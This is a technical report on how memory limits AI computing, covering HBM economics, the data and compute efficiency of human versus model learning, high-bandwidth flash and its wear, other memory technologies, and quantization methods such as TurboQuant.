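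The benefit of adding capacity depends heavily on the model's size. If the weights filled 100 GB instead of 300, doubling the capacity would raise output by only 18%, while doubling the bandwidth would still double it. Under the rule above, doubling capacity raises output more than doubling bandwidth only when the weights fill over two-thirds of the original memory.

Developers can also make up for limited memory capacity by spreading one copy of a model over several chips. If eight of these chips shared the 300 GB model, and the links between them added no delay, each chip would produce about 2,370 tokens a second. Doubling every chip's capacity would then raise that rate by only 5%. The large gain in the table is therefore a best case for added capacity, which applies when a model nearly fills the memory available to it. In practice the links do add delay, so larger memories would also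 help by letting a model run on fewer chips.

Mixture-of-experts models help less when they serve many users at once. Suppose the 300 GB model used a random tenth of its weights for each token. One user would need only 30 GB at each step, but 16 users would mostly need different weights. Together they would use about 81% of the weights (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so total output would rise only from 550 to about 650 tokens a second.

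### What cheaper memory would save

A new memory technology might also be no faster than HBM but cheaper. HBM accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If its price fell by a fraction c, each dollar spent on components would buy

1 / (1 − 0.63c)

times as many chips. Halving the price gives 1.46 times as many, and free HBM gives 2.7 times. With compute growing fivefold a year, those gains are worth about 3 months and 7 months of growth. No reduction in the price of HBM could yield more, because the other 37% of the cost would remain.

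The 63% share is an estimate. When Epoch AI varies only the cost of HBM, the share ranges from 60% to 67%, so free HBM would give a gain of 2.5 to 3.0 times. Taking every component's cost to an extreme widens the range to 54–73% and the gain to 2.2–3.7 times, or roughly 6 to 10 months of growth.

HBM prices have changed since 2025. If the price of HBM had doubled and nothing else had changed, HBM would make up 77% of component cost, and free HBM would yield 4.4 times as many chips per dollar. This figure is larger because the chip would cost more to begin with, while a chip with free memory would cost the same in both cases.

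Buyers of computing also pay for much more than components, including the chip designer's profit, servers, buildings and electricity. If components made up a fifth of the full cost (an illustrative figure), free HBM would let the same budget buy only 14% more computing, or about one month of growth.

### Why a shortage differs from a high price

These savings assume that designers can buy as much HBM as they are willing to pay for, but Epoch AI's evidence suggests that they could not in 2025. Money saved on memory could have bought more logic dies that year, but not more HBM.

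Suppose memory makers can supply enough HBM for 100 chips a month and designers want to build 150. Halving the price of HBM would save designers money, but they would still build only 100 chips. Output would rise only if memory makers produced more HBM or designers used less of it in each chip. A technology that doubled the supply of HBM at the same price would be worth more to designers than one that halved its price, as long as they had enough of every other part.

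In late 2025 the four large chip designers were already using 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. With unlimited HBM they could have used the rest, but that would have raised their output by at most 18% to 25%, assuming each chip needed the same amount of packaging. That increase is equal to one to two months of growth. New memory will relieve more of the shortage if TSMC keeps adding packaging capacity, which raises this limit.

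### What human learning proves

Better training methods would free chips that developers already own. Research and training used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Making all of that work three times as efficient would free a third of the company's computing for other uses. Even if the work needed no computing at all, the computing available to serve users would only double. But a developer could instead keep using the chips for training and produce a more capable model, and that limit would not apply to the gains in capability.

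The main reason to expect large gains is that people learn language from far less of it than AI models do. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 to a million times as much. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

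Evolution may account for part of the gap. Frank (2023), comparing children with language models, puts it first among three possible explanations, since infants may be born with some knowledge of objects and events. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post published shortly before Patel's essay, cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar visual cues from a video game. The time people needed to finish rose from less than 2 minutes to more than 20, which suggests that they had relied heavily on what they already knew. But Patel points out that the human genome holds only about 3 GB, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning, but not the equivalent of a trained model.

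A child also sees, hears and touches. The LessWrong post estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains, which would erase the gap. Patel's own estimate for the senses is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would leave a 100- to 10,000-fold gap. The best evidence that sensory data does not explain the gap is that people born blind are just as competent except at tasks that need sight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this observation in the comments on the post and notes that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data.

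Some of Patel's readers object to how he compares the learning efficiency of people and language models. One commenter on his essay points out that people would be much worse than models at predicting the next token, which makes that task a poor basis for comparison. The commenter adds that models may learn a language faster than people when they learn it from material in their prompt. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the size of the gap but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". Patel replies to such doubts that trained models still need a great deal of data for each new skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, while an educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors.

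The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but brains can learn things from a given amount of experience that no existing program can learn from the same experience. Byrnes gives the example that nobody has a general learning program that could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

That does not mean anyone is close to building one. Another commenter on Patel's essay accepts the brain as proof that one can exist but suggests that matching it could take $100 trillion of research. People who agree that something fundamental is missing also draw opposite conclusions. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will eventually need only about one gaming processor, even for training. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same gap that such AI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it.

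### Why less data can mean more compute

Training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. A method that needs a tenth of the data therefore saves nine-tenths of the compute only if the model stays the same size and does not go over the data more often. Most of the obvious ways to save data use a larger model or more passes over the data.

The simplest is to use a larger model. Researchers describe a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, with an equation of the form

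loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the second term is β/α times the third. An infinitely large model would remove the second term. The third could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss, which would allow the developer to cut the data by a factor of

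(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Qin and colleagues fitted α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, which gives a factor of about 8.5, or between 6 and 13 using the ends of their 95% intervals. This supports Patel's claim that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, so size alone cannot explain a gap of thousands. A commenter replies that small improvements in loss can bring large improvements in ability, so the equation might miss a point at which larger models suddenly learn much faster. That is possible, but the commenter offers no evidence of such a threshold.

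Under the same equation, halving the data requires a model 2.5 times as large and 1.25 times the compute. Using a quarter of the data requires a model 15 times as large and nearly 4 times the compute, and using an eighth requires thousands of times the compute. These figures are extrapolated from models of at most 600 million weights, but compute would rise steeply with any constants of this kind.

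Larger models would also make the memory shortage worse. Patel estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A model with a one-byte weight for each synapse would take up 100 terabytes, the entire memory of about 350 Rubin processors.

Developers can also save data by training on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research that found that up to four passes over the same text work nearly as well as fresh text. Four passes take four times the compute of one. Qin and colleagues find that the benefit then runs out, and sooner for larger models. For a model with 600 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, their fitted equation implies that unlimited repetition is worth at most about four extra sets of fresh text. For a model with 70 billion weights, far outside the range they tested, the equation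 gives only about 0.6 of a set.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tests the extreme of this trade, with only 200 million tokens, by coincidence Patel's figure for a childhood, and no limit on compute. The researchers combined larger models, repeated passes over the text and ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are averaged). They estimated that, with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.17 times less data than a standard method to perform equally well. For this much text, the usual way to make the best use of compute is to train a model with 10 million weights for one pass. Training one of their 300-million-weight models for 16 passes takes 480 times as much compute, and training an ensemble of eight takes about 3,800 times as much.

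The method of Kim and colleagues addresses a shortage of text rather than computing. They note that the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. The method might be worth the extra computing to a developer running out of text, but it would not help one waiting for chips.

The brain may be making a similar trade. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. A comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests estimating the compute a person uses in learning by multiplying that figure by a billion seconds, or about 31 years. This gives 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Llama 3 70B needed. On these figures, the brain uses several thousand times as much compute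 per word as Llama's training did, and its advantage is much smaller in compute than in data. The estimate is very loose. Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second at up to 10%, and that would raise the total a million-fold, far above the compute of any model.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches the same conclusion from machine-learning research. Programs that learn video games from a few hours of play use extra computation on each moment of play, for example by planning inside a learned simulation of the game. According to the post, most further savings in data are likely to require more compute in the same way. It allows for exceptions, such as a short warm-up on artificial patterns that saves both data and compute. This warm-up is one of the methods researchers have tested directly.

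The essayist Gwern thinks a much larger exception might exist. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes training very large networks with unusually big changes to the weights at each step. Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training, then settle into a solution that works well on new material. Gwern expects the method to save both data and compute, but the 2024 proposal remains untested. If it worked, it would relieve the shortage of computing, unlike Kim and colleagues' method.

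## New memory hardware: prototypes, simulations and product plans

Better memory helps only once factories can make it in quantity. A new memory usually climbs five steps on the way there:

1. Laboratory cell: researchers show that a structure can store data, often with only a few cells or layers.
2. Test chip: a maker produces a working chip and measures its speed, power and lifetime.
3. Customer samples: buyers receive early units to design around.
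4. Qualified product: a buyer has tested the memory and approved it for its own products.
5. Volume production: factories ship it in bulk.

Tape-out is the step just before the test chip, when engineers finish a design and commit it to the masks used to print the chip. Makers can measure a memory only once they have a chip, so figures for earlier stages come from simulations or the maker's own targets.

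### Faster HBM

Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie*, a Czech news report, says that Samsung began volume shipments of HBM4 in early 2026 and sent out the first samples of its successor, HBM4E, at about the same time. Megaobzor's *Память HBM4E от Samsung успешно протестирована в видеокартах NVIDIA серии Rubin Ultra*, a Russian report, dates those samples to May. According to the South Korean outlet Hankyung, which Centrum.cz cites, HBM4E passed Nvidia's qualification tests at the end of September. Samsung has not announced contracts, volumes or a mass-production date for HBM4E.

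HBM4E sends up to 16 gigabits per second through each connection. If it keeps HBM4's 2,048 connections, each stack would deliver about 4.1 terabytes a second, compared with 2.75 in Nvidia's Rubin processor, which gets 22 terabytes a second from eight stacks. A chip limited by memory bandwidth could then produce up to 49% more tokens with the same number of stacks. But a 12-layer stack still holds only 48 GB, and HBM4E doesn't reduce the silicon needed per gigabyte.

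The more unusual change is in the base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack that manages the memory. Samsung makes HBM4E's base die with a 4-nanometre logic process, which lets customers add their own circuits. Nvidia plans to move the memory controller from its processor to the base die, which would free space on the processor for arithmetic. Megaobzor reports that HBM4E production will rise from about 20,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 50,000 in 2027. It also calls this a doubling, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

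### How high-bandwidth flash works

Flash stores a bit as electric charge trapped in a cell, where it stays even without power. Each read is slow, so high-bandwidth flash (HBF) performs many at once. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack of 16 flash chips, each divided into 32 sections called planes. A read takes 1 to 2 microseconds and returns a 4-kilobyte page from each plane. Reading all 512 planes at once returns about 2 megabytes, which works out to 1 to 2 terabytes a second.

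Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for one stack of each kind:

| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Delay before data arrives | Thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Power | Under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Tolerance of rewriting | Low | High |

The HBF stack has ten times the capacity of the HBM4 stack but the same bandwidth, so reading its entire contents takes 313 milliseconds instead of 29. A dense model that filled an HBF stack would therefore give each user only about three tokens a second.

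HBF is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which read a small part of their weights for each token. Oliveira and colleagues give the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights as 795 GB, which would fill most of the memory of three Rubin processors but fit in two HBF stacks. If the 49 billion weights the model uses for each token (3% of the total) take up a proportional share of the bytes, two stacks could deliver them in 7.4 milliseconds, fast enough to give one user about 130 tokens a second. With many users at once, each would get tokens more slowly, because they need different parts of the model.

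*Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (ServerNews, 2026) reports on internal tests by Sandisk, the American flash maker that proposed HBF. Based on these tests, Sandisk claims that one processor with HBF could run a model that needs eight with HBM, and that four with HBF could match the output of those eight. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, HBF's performance when reading weights was within 2.2% of HBM's. These results are preliminary, and Sandisk presented them on the day it announced the tape-out of its first HBF die, so they probably come from modelling rather than finished stacks.

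### Hiding the slow reads

A processor can keep a slow memory busy by requesting data early. The amount of data requested but not yet received must equal the memory's bandwidth multiplied by its delay. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) assumes that HBF delivers 2 terabytes a second with a 20-microsecond delay, which gives 40 megabytes. At the same bandwidth, HBM needs only 2 megabytes because its delay is about 1 microsecond. Existing processors cannot keep track of enough requests to cover 40 megabytes. In the paper's simulations of seven dense models, an A100-class processor that fetched weights from HBF only when it needed them ran 10.8 times slower on average than it did with an ideal HBF that had HBM's delay.

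Their remedy relies on a model reading its weights in the same order every time. Software records the order once, and the processor then requests each page shortly before it needs it. With a 40-megabyte buffer, this restored 92.4% of the ideal speed. An earlier design called H³, which fetches pages in the order of their addresses, reached only 43.1% with a buffer eight times as large. That comparison is less certain than the main result, because Saxena and colleagues built their own version of H³ after finding that its designers had not described it fully. They also replayed the recorded orders on real processors and measured an overhead of 1% to 3%, but no one has yet tested the method with HBF.

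HBF's large reads cause a separate problem. Processors multiply matrices in small rectangular tiles, but memory usually stores a matrix as long rows or columns. *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 128-by-128 tile with one byte per number. Each row of the tile needs 128 bytes, but HBF returns at least 4,096, or 32 times as much. In simulation, these oversized reads and HBF's longer delay slowed processors by an average of 1.6 to 6.7 times, depending on the layout. Rearranging the weights so that each page holds a small rectangle of the matrix, and fetching pages in advance, brought performance to within 10% of HBM.

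These studies suggest that engineers can solve the problem of slow reads, but the solutions require changes to processors as well as memory. Ju and colleagues assume a delay of 5 microseconds and Saxena and colleagues assume 20, and tests of finished stacks will show which is closer to the real figure.

### Power and wear

Estimates of HBF's power use range from about the same as HBM's to four times as much. Sandisk says its stacks will nearly match HBM4's power use. Ma and Patterson allow for up to twice as much as HBM4, while Saxena and colleagues use figures of 160 watts for an HBF stack and 40 for an HBM4 stack at equal bandwidth. Eight HBF stacks reading at full speed would need 1,280 watts by Saxena and colleagues' figures, or 640 at Ma and Patterson's upper limit, compared with 320 for eight HBM4 stacks.

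A stack that uses more power can still save energy overall if its extra capacity lets the processor avoid repeating computation. Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, simulated processors running AI agents, which return to the same conversation many times. With more memory, a processor can keep each conversation's KV cache instead of computing it again. On GLM-5.2, a large mixture-of-experts model, adding HBF cut energy use by 23%, and by 62% when conversations were five times as long. Those savings came from keeping the weights in HBM and moving older parts of the cache to flash. At the original conversation length, putting all the weights in flash raised energy use by 9% to 34%. On Qwen3-32B, a smaller dense model, adding HBF raised energy use by 16% even with the weights in HBM.

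Oliveira and colleagues put the weights in high-bandwidth flash and found that this used about 10% less energy than HBM alone. The HBM-only system also needed 3.1 times as many processors to produce a token every 50 milliseconds. They mainly studied small systems with few users, where processors bought for their memory would otherwise sit partly idle.

Flash also wears out, after 10,000 to 100,000 erase cycles according to Saxena and colleagues. Their system could write only about 1 GB a second on average if it had to last three years, compared with 2,000 GB a second for reading. Llama 3 70B produces about 0.33 MB of KV cache per token, so a chip handling 3,000 tokens a second would reach that write limit if it wrote all of its cache to flash.

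Ma and Patterson therefore rule out HBF for the cache. Yu and colleagues argue that it can work if the software schedules requests carefully. In their Qwen3-32B simulation, flash lasted 0.99 years when the system took requests in order of arrival. It lasted 13.63 years when the system prioritized conversations still in memory and kept 10% of the space free, because it moved data in and out less often. Both figures assume 100,000 erase cycles. With 10,000, flash would last about 1.4 years under the better schedule.

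Reading wears out flash indirectly. Each read slightly disturbs neighbouring cells, so after 100,000 to a million reads of a block (a group of 1,024 pages), the controller must copy the data elsewhere and erase the old block. A 512 GB stack reading at full speed would read each block about 3,000 times a second and reach that limit in 33 seconds to 5.5 minutes. If every such refresh used up one of 100,000 erase cycles, the stack would last between five weeks and a little over a year of continuous reading. Oliveira and colleagues propose a spare plane in each chip so that copying does not delay reads, but each refresh would still require an erasure. This rough estimate may be too pessimistic, since makers might design cells that tolerate more reads and few stacks would run at full speed all the time. Even so, lifetime under constant reading is one of the most important things to measure on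 the first samples.

### Why flash suits running a model but not training it

A model's weights stay fixed while it serves users, so the operator can write them to flash once and read them millions of times. But training changes every weight at each update. With 2.1 million tokens per update, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments, training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 million updates. Flash that survives 100,000 erase cycles would wear out after 1.4% of the run. Spreading the writes over all 512 GB of a stack would raise that to only about 5%. Writing the 140 GB of weights at 1 GB a second would also take more than two minutes per update.

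Reinforcement learning falls between these cases. The chips that generate attempts use fixed weights until the next update arrives. If the model fills the flash, 100,000 cycles spread over three years would allow new weights every 16 minutes, while 10,000 cycles would allow them only every two and a half hours or more. Developers who update the model after every batch of attempts would probably need to keep its weights in HBM.

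HBF could also hold reference material that changes slowly. Ma and Patterson suggest storing copies of web pages for search, large code libraries for programming and collections of research papers for tutoring.

### Whether flash could ease the shortage

HBF uses flash chips in place of DRAM, so makers could add AI memory without using more DRAM wafers. The gain depends on how much of each processor's HBM it could replace. To test this, Yu and colleagues simulated replacing some of the HBM stacks around a processor with HBF. In the simulation, 16 processors ran GLM-5.2 on the same set of conversations.

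| Stacks per processor | Time to finish all the work | Average time per token for a user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 HBM | 7,959 seconds | 161 milliseconds |
| 6 HBM, 2 HBF | 4,044 seconds | 234 milliseconds |
| 4 HBM, 4 HBF | 4,408 seconds | 258 milliseconds |
| 2 HBM, 6 HBF | 4,944 seconds | 279 milliseconds |
| 8 HBM, 8 HBF (fastest version) | 3,531 seconds | 182 milliseconds |

With half the HBM, the processors finished the work in 45% less time, although each user waited 60% longer for a token. If real hardware behaved the same way, the present supply of HBM could equip twice as many processors, as long as logic dies and packaging were available. The simulation assumed HBM stacks of only 24 GB, so processors with newer, larger stacks would probably gain less. On Qwen3-32B, replacing half the HBM made the work take 6% longer and use 22% more energy. The HBM-only version of the simulator came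 within 4% of real processors' running times, but the simulator's figures for HBF are extrapolations.

The supply of flash is limited too. The HBF designs store one bit per cell to gain speed and endurance, whereas much ordinary flash stores three. A 512 GB stack therefore uses as many cells as about 1.5 terabytes of three-bit flash. According to Counterpoint Research's *SanDisk Investor Day* (2026), Sandisk has also promised eight other buyers about half of the bits it will produce in fiscal 2027 and two-thirds in fiscal 2028. TrendForce forecasts a surplus of flash in 2027, which would make it easier to divert production to HBF, but high profits on ordinary flash would make the switch less attractive.

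Sandisk also has no flash wafer factory of its own. It shares production with the Japanese company Kioxia, which has not joined the HBF consortium. ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* calls it unlikely that the joint venture would make HBF wafers for Sandisk alone. Sandisk is considering its own production. According to a report in April, it was working with suppliers on a pilot line due to start near the end of 2026, probably in Japan.

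### When high-bandwidth flash could arrive

Sandisk said in 2025 that HBF would offer up to eight times HBM's capacity at a similar cost. On its November 2025 earnings call, the company said it expected the memory at the end of 2026 and the controller in 2027, according to Statementdog's *Sandisk Corp (SNDK) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Quartr's *Sandisk (SNDK) Mizuho Technology Conference 2026 summary* shows that the company still expected to launch products in late 2026 and 2027.

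In August 2026, Sandisk announced that it had taped out its first HBF die and would have samples of the first product for running AI models in 2027 (StorageReview, *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die*). On the October earnings call, chief executive David Goeckeler repeated the 2027 date for customer samples (Eastmoney, *闪迪CEO：首款高带宽闪存（HBF）已完成流片*, 2026). The 2028 date for mass production comes from notes by analysts at Mizuho Securities and Goldman Sachs, cited in TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product, Targets 2027 Samples* (2026).

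The schedule has slipped by up to a year, depending on which dates one compares. The April report expected commercial production in 2027, while the analysts expect it in 2028. Sandisk's own plan has changed less, since a usable stack needs a controller, which the company had always expected in 2027. But no customer has announced a processor that will use HBF, and buyers usually test samples for months before approving them.

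SK Hynix is developing HBF with Sandisk. In August 2026 the two companies published the first specification, for stacks that hold up to 512 GB and transfer up to 3 terabytes a second, according to Wang's *SK Hynix, Sandisk release first HBF specs* (2026). TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* lists three speed grades, starting at about 0.4 terabytes a second. Google, Meta and the chip designer Tenstorrent have joined the consortium, so some likely buyers are at least involved in the design.

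HBM will have improved by 2028. Sandisk aims for 1.6 terabytes a second from its first HBF stacks, about 40% of what HBM4E could deliver. For the third generation, with 1.5 terabytes of capacity, it is targeting 3.2 terabytes a second, which would still be slower than HBM4E. HBF's lasting advantage would therefore be capacity. Ma and Patterson expect that advantage to grow, because flash capacity still doubles every three years while DRAM is improving more slowly.

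A phone needs much less bandwidth, but where the data is stored still matters. In *Technology solutions targeting the performance of gen-AI inference in resource constrained platforms*, Kundu, Klein and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast a model with 13 billion weights would run on a phone-class processor with fast flash. With ordinary phone DRAM and all the data in flash, it would produce at most about 5.5 tokens a second. With DRAM three times as fast, holding the data the model uses to look back over earlier text, it would reach 12.5 tokens a second, above the target of 10.

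### Computing inside the memory and beside it

Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. Yu and colleagues report that reading a 16-bit weight from HBM takes about 54 picojoules, while multiplying and adding it takes 0.38. Processing-in-memory reduces the energy needed to move data by placing small processors on the DRAM chip, next to the banks that hold the data. Samsung and SK Hynix have both built such chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that the approach gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt.

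Patel and Singh call processing-in-memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, but Ma and Patterson think it is a poor fit for large models in data centres. Their main objection is that the software would be hard to write. Each small processor can work only on its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so a programmer would have to divide the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B's weights into at least 2,200 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. The processors also take up space that could hold memory, and logic made in DRAM factories is slow and uses a lot of power.

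Ma and Patterson prefer processing-near-memory, which puts the arithmetic on a separate chip near the memory. It offers 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and each piece can be 16 to 32 GB, so five to nine pieces would hold the same model. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, because Patel and Singh's survey covers both approaches under one heading. Ma and Patterson see a better case for processing-in-memory in phones, which run smaller models for a single user.

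### Memory stacked on logic

Memory usually connects to a processor along the processor's edges, where space is limited. Stacking the two lets connections run through the whole surface. The simpler version puts arithmetic circuits in HBM's base die. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would leave bandwidth unchanged but cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. A custom stack with denser connections could also raise bandwidth.

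The main obstacle is heat, because a stack has less surface to cool for the same amount of circuitry. Decode needs little arithmetic, so designers could limit the heat by running the logic slowly and at low voltage, but this would make the chips less useful for prefill and pre-training. Memory makers and chip designers may also need a common standard for the connection. Samsung's 4-nanometre base die for HBM4E is a step towards putting processor logic in the memory stack, but moving a memory controller to the base die is much easier than moving a processor's main calculations.

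In *NOVA*, Jung, Min and Kim (2026) combine this approach with processors placed above each layer of DRAM. In their evaluation, the design produced 4.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary AI processor and was five times as energy-efficient. It depends on a new type of DRAM cell that manufacturers do not yet mass-produce.

### Chips built around SRAM

SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor. It takes up much more space than DRAM because it uses several transistors per bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor. Nvidia's H200 has a 50-megabyte SRAM cache, and Llama 3 70B's weights would fill 2,800 such caches. The American companies Groq and Cerebras designed chips that devote far more of their area to SRAM, and Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer. Reading weights from SRAM on the same chip avoids the bandwidth limit, and a system that used only SRAM would need no HBM.

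Both companies already sell their chips, so SRAM is much further along in development than HBF. But language models outgrew the chips' SRAM capacity, and Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external DRAM. Using more SRAM would also shift demand from memory factories to the advanced logic factories that Epoch AI expects to become the next bottleneck. SRAM chips are therefore most useful where customers will pay for very fast answers, and less useful for increasing the total supply of AI computing.

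### New kinds of DRAM and other cells

DRAM makers are running out of ways to shrink their cells. A present-day cell covers 6F², where F is the smallest feature the factory can print. Turning the cell's transistor upright reduces the area to 4F², so 1.5 times as many cells fit in the same space. Jung and colleagues calculate that moving the control circuits to a second wafer, bonded on top, would bring the total gain to about twofold. Such a change would relieve the shortage directly, because each DRAM wafer would yield more bits. But it would be difficult to manufacture, because the upright transistor needs a new process and the two wafers have to be joined with very fine connections.

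Three-dimensional DRAM would go further by building many layers of cells within one chip, as flash makers already do. Jung and colleagues report that it needs at least 30 layers to match the density of a recent conventional process, and that DRAM makers' most advanced prototypes have five. The technology is therefore still at an early stage. At five layers it stores far less than the memory it would replace, so makers have no reason to sell early versions to AI companies.

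Some researchers are developing cells that store data without using charge. Magnetic memory stores a bit in the direction of a tiny magnet, resistive memory in the electrical resistance of a thin film, and phase-change memory in whether a speck of material is glassy or crystalline. All three keep their data without power and could in principle be read faster and rewritten more times than flash. Their main obstacle is cost per bit at large capacities. Intel sold a memory of this kind, called Optane, but decided in 2022 to end the business.

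### Memory shared between servers

The Compute Express Link (CXL) connection standard lets several servers share one pool of memory. An operator can buy less memory in total, because servers rarely all need their maximum at once. Pooling eases the shortage of memory capacity but not of bandwidth. Yu and colleagues put the speed of a common server link, the kind that CXL also uses, at 63 GB a second in each direction, about 350 times slower than Rubin's HBM. Reading Llama 3 70B's weights over such a link would take 2.2 seconds for every token. Pools are therefore better suited to storing data for conversations that are waiting for the user's next message.

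Kioxia prefers this route to HBF. ServerNews reports that Kioxia plans to combine fast flash with CXL as an alternative to DRAM, and that in August 2025 it showed a prototype module with 5 TB of capacity and 64 GB/s of bandwidth. In a separate demonstration with Nvidia, it connected 144 ordinary flash drives to a rack of 72 processors. According to TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM*, the drives held about 82 times as much as the rack's HBM but delivered about 1/320 of its bandwidth. Evaluation samples of GP2, a faster drive designed for this purpose, are due at the end of 2027. Kioxia's researchers present such drives as a supplement to HBM.

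Faster links would help any system that spreads a model over several chips. Ma and Patterson suggest routing messages through fewer switches, having switches combine results on the way, and having processors keep small incoming messages in SRAM. These changes would reduce waiting during decode without adding memory.

### How far each candidate has got

| Candidate | Constraint it relieves | Readiness | Earliest stated date | Kind of evidence |
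|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Bandwidth | Volume production | Early 2026 | Product on silicon; shipment date from Centrum.cz |
| HBM4E (Samsung) | Bandwidth | Qualified by Nvidia, September 2026 | No production date | Maker's figures; press report of Nvidia's tests |
| High-bandwidth flash (Sandisk, SK Hynix) | Capacity; demand for DRAM | First die taped out, August 2026 | Samples 2027; production 2028 | Maker's targets, analysts' notes and simulations |
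| Processing-in-memory | Bandwidth and energy | Test chips, as listed by Ma and Patterson in 2026 | None given | Silicon; estimates for large models |
| Arithmetic in or near the memory stack | Bandwidth and energy | Research designs, 2026 | None given | Estimates and simulation |
| SRAM chips (Groq, Cerebras) | Bandwidth; demand for HBM | On sale | Available now | Products on silicon |
| DRAM with 4F² cells | DRAM supply and capacity | Development, as of 2026 | None given | Researchers' density estimates |
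| Three-dimensional DRAM | DRAM supply and capacity | Five-layer prototypes, reported by Jung and colleagues in 2026 | None given | Laboratory silicon |
| Magnetic, resistive and phase-change memory | Capacity | Laboratory stage as main memory for AI chips | None given | General properties of the cells |
| Pooled memory and fast flash drives (Kioxia) | Capacity | Prototype module, August 2025 | GP2 drive samples, end of 2027 | Prototype, demonstration and maker's figures |

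## Experiments with software that needs less memory

Most of the new memory hardware is at least a year from volume production, but software can reduce how much memory a model needs on chips already in use. Engineers can store each number in fewer bits, design models that keep less data per token, move rarely used data to cheaper memory, or reduce the data kept in memory during training. These methods save memory capacity, bandwidth or, in a few cases, both.

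### Storing weights in fewer bits

Models usually compute with 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds each number to one of a few levels so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits, for example, are enough to label 16 levels. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts both the memory they occupy and the bandwidth needed to read them to a quarter. A Rubin processor would read the 4-bit weights of Llama 3 70B in 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 6.4 milliseconds for the 16-bit weights.

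The main difficulty is outliers. Suppose most numbers in a group lie between −1 and 1, but one is 100. Sixteen evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100 would be about 13 apart, and the two nearest zero would be about −7 and 7. Every ordinary number would round to one of those two, keeping only its sign. Patel and Singh report that outliers of about this size appear in the intermediate results of models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights. The weights are easier to compress. GPTQ, a method that compensates for each rounding error, can reduce a model with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in a few GPU-hours, with little loss of accuracy.

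Some developers already release models at this precision. Oliveira and colleagues give a size of 795 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights, or about half a byte (4 bits) per weight. Going much lower probably requires a different kind of training. *Scaling Down Beats Scaling Up*, a January 2026 essay by a Meta researcher, describes experiments in which models at 3 or 4 bits were essentially compressed versions of the originals, while models at 2 bits or fewer had to learn different internal representations. Microsoft's BitNet, trained from the start at 1.58 bits per weight, fits 2 billion weights in 400 MB, but the leading models have hundreds of times as many weights.

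### TurboQuant and the KV cache

The KV cache grows while the model is answering, so software must compress each new entry immediately, without studying the data first. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, present a method from Google that does this in three steps:

1. Rotate each list of numbers at random. This spreads any outlier across all the positions, so every number follows the same known bell-shaped distribution.
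2. Round each number to the nearest level in a table computed in advance for that distribution.
3. Where needed, spend one more bit per number on a rough record of the rounding error. Without it, the products that attention calculates from the rounded numbers would be slightly biased.

Each extra bit cuts the squared error roughly fourfold. The error is about 12% of the list's squared length at 2 bits, 3% at 3 bits and 0.9% at 4 bits. Zandieh and colleagues prove that no method using b bits per number can get this error below 1/4ᵇ on the hardest inputs, and that TurboQuant's error is at most 2.7 times that limit. Even a perfect method would therefore save less than three-quarters of a bit per number on such inputs. Much larger savings would have to come from exploiting patterns in the cache or from changing the model.

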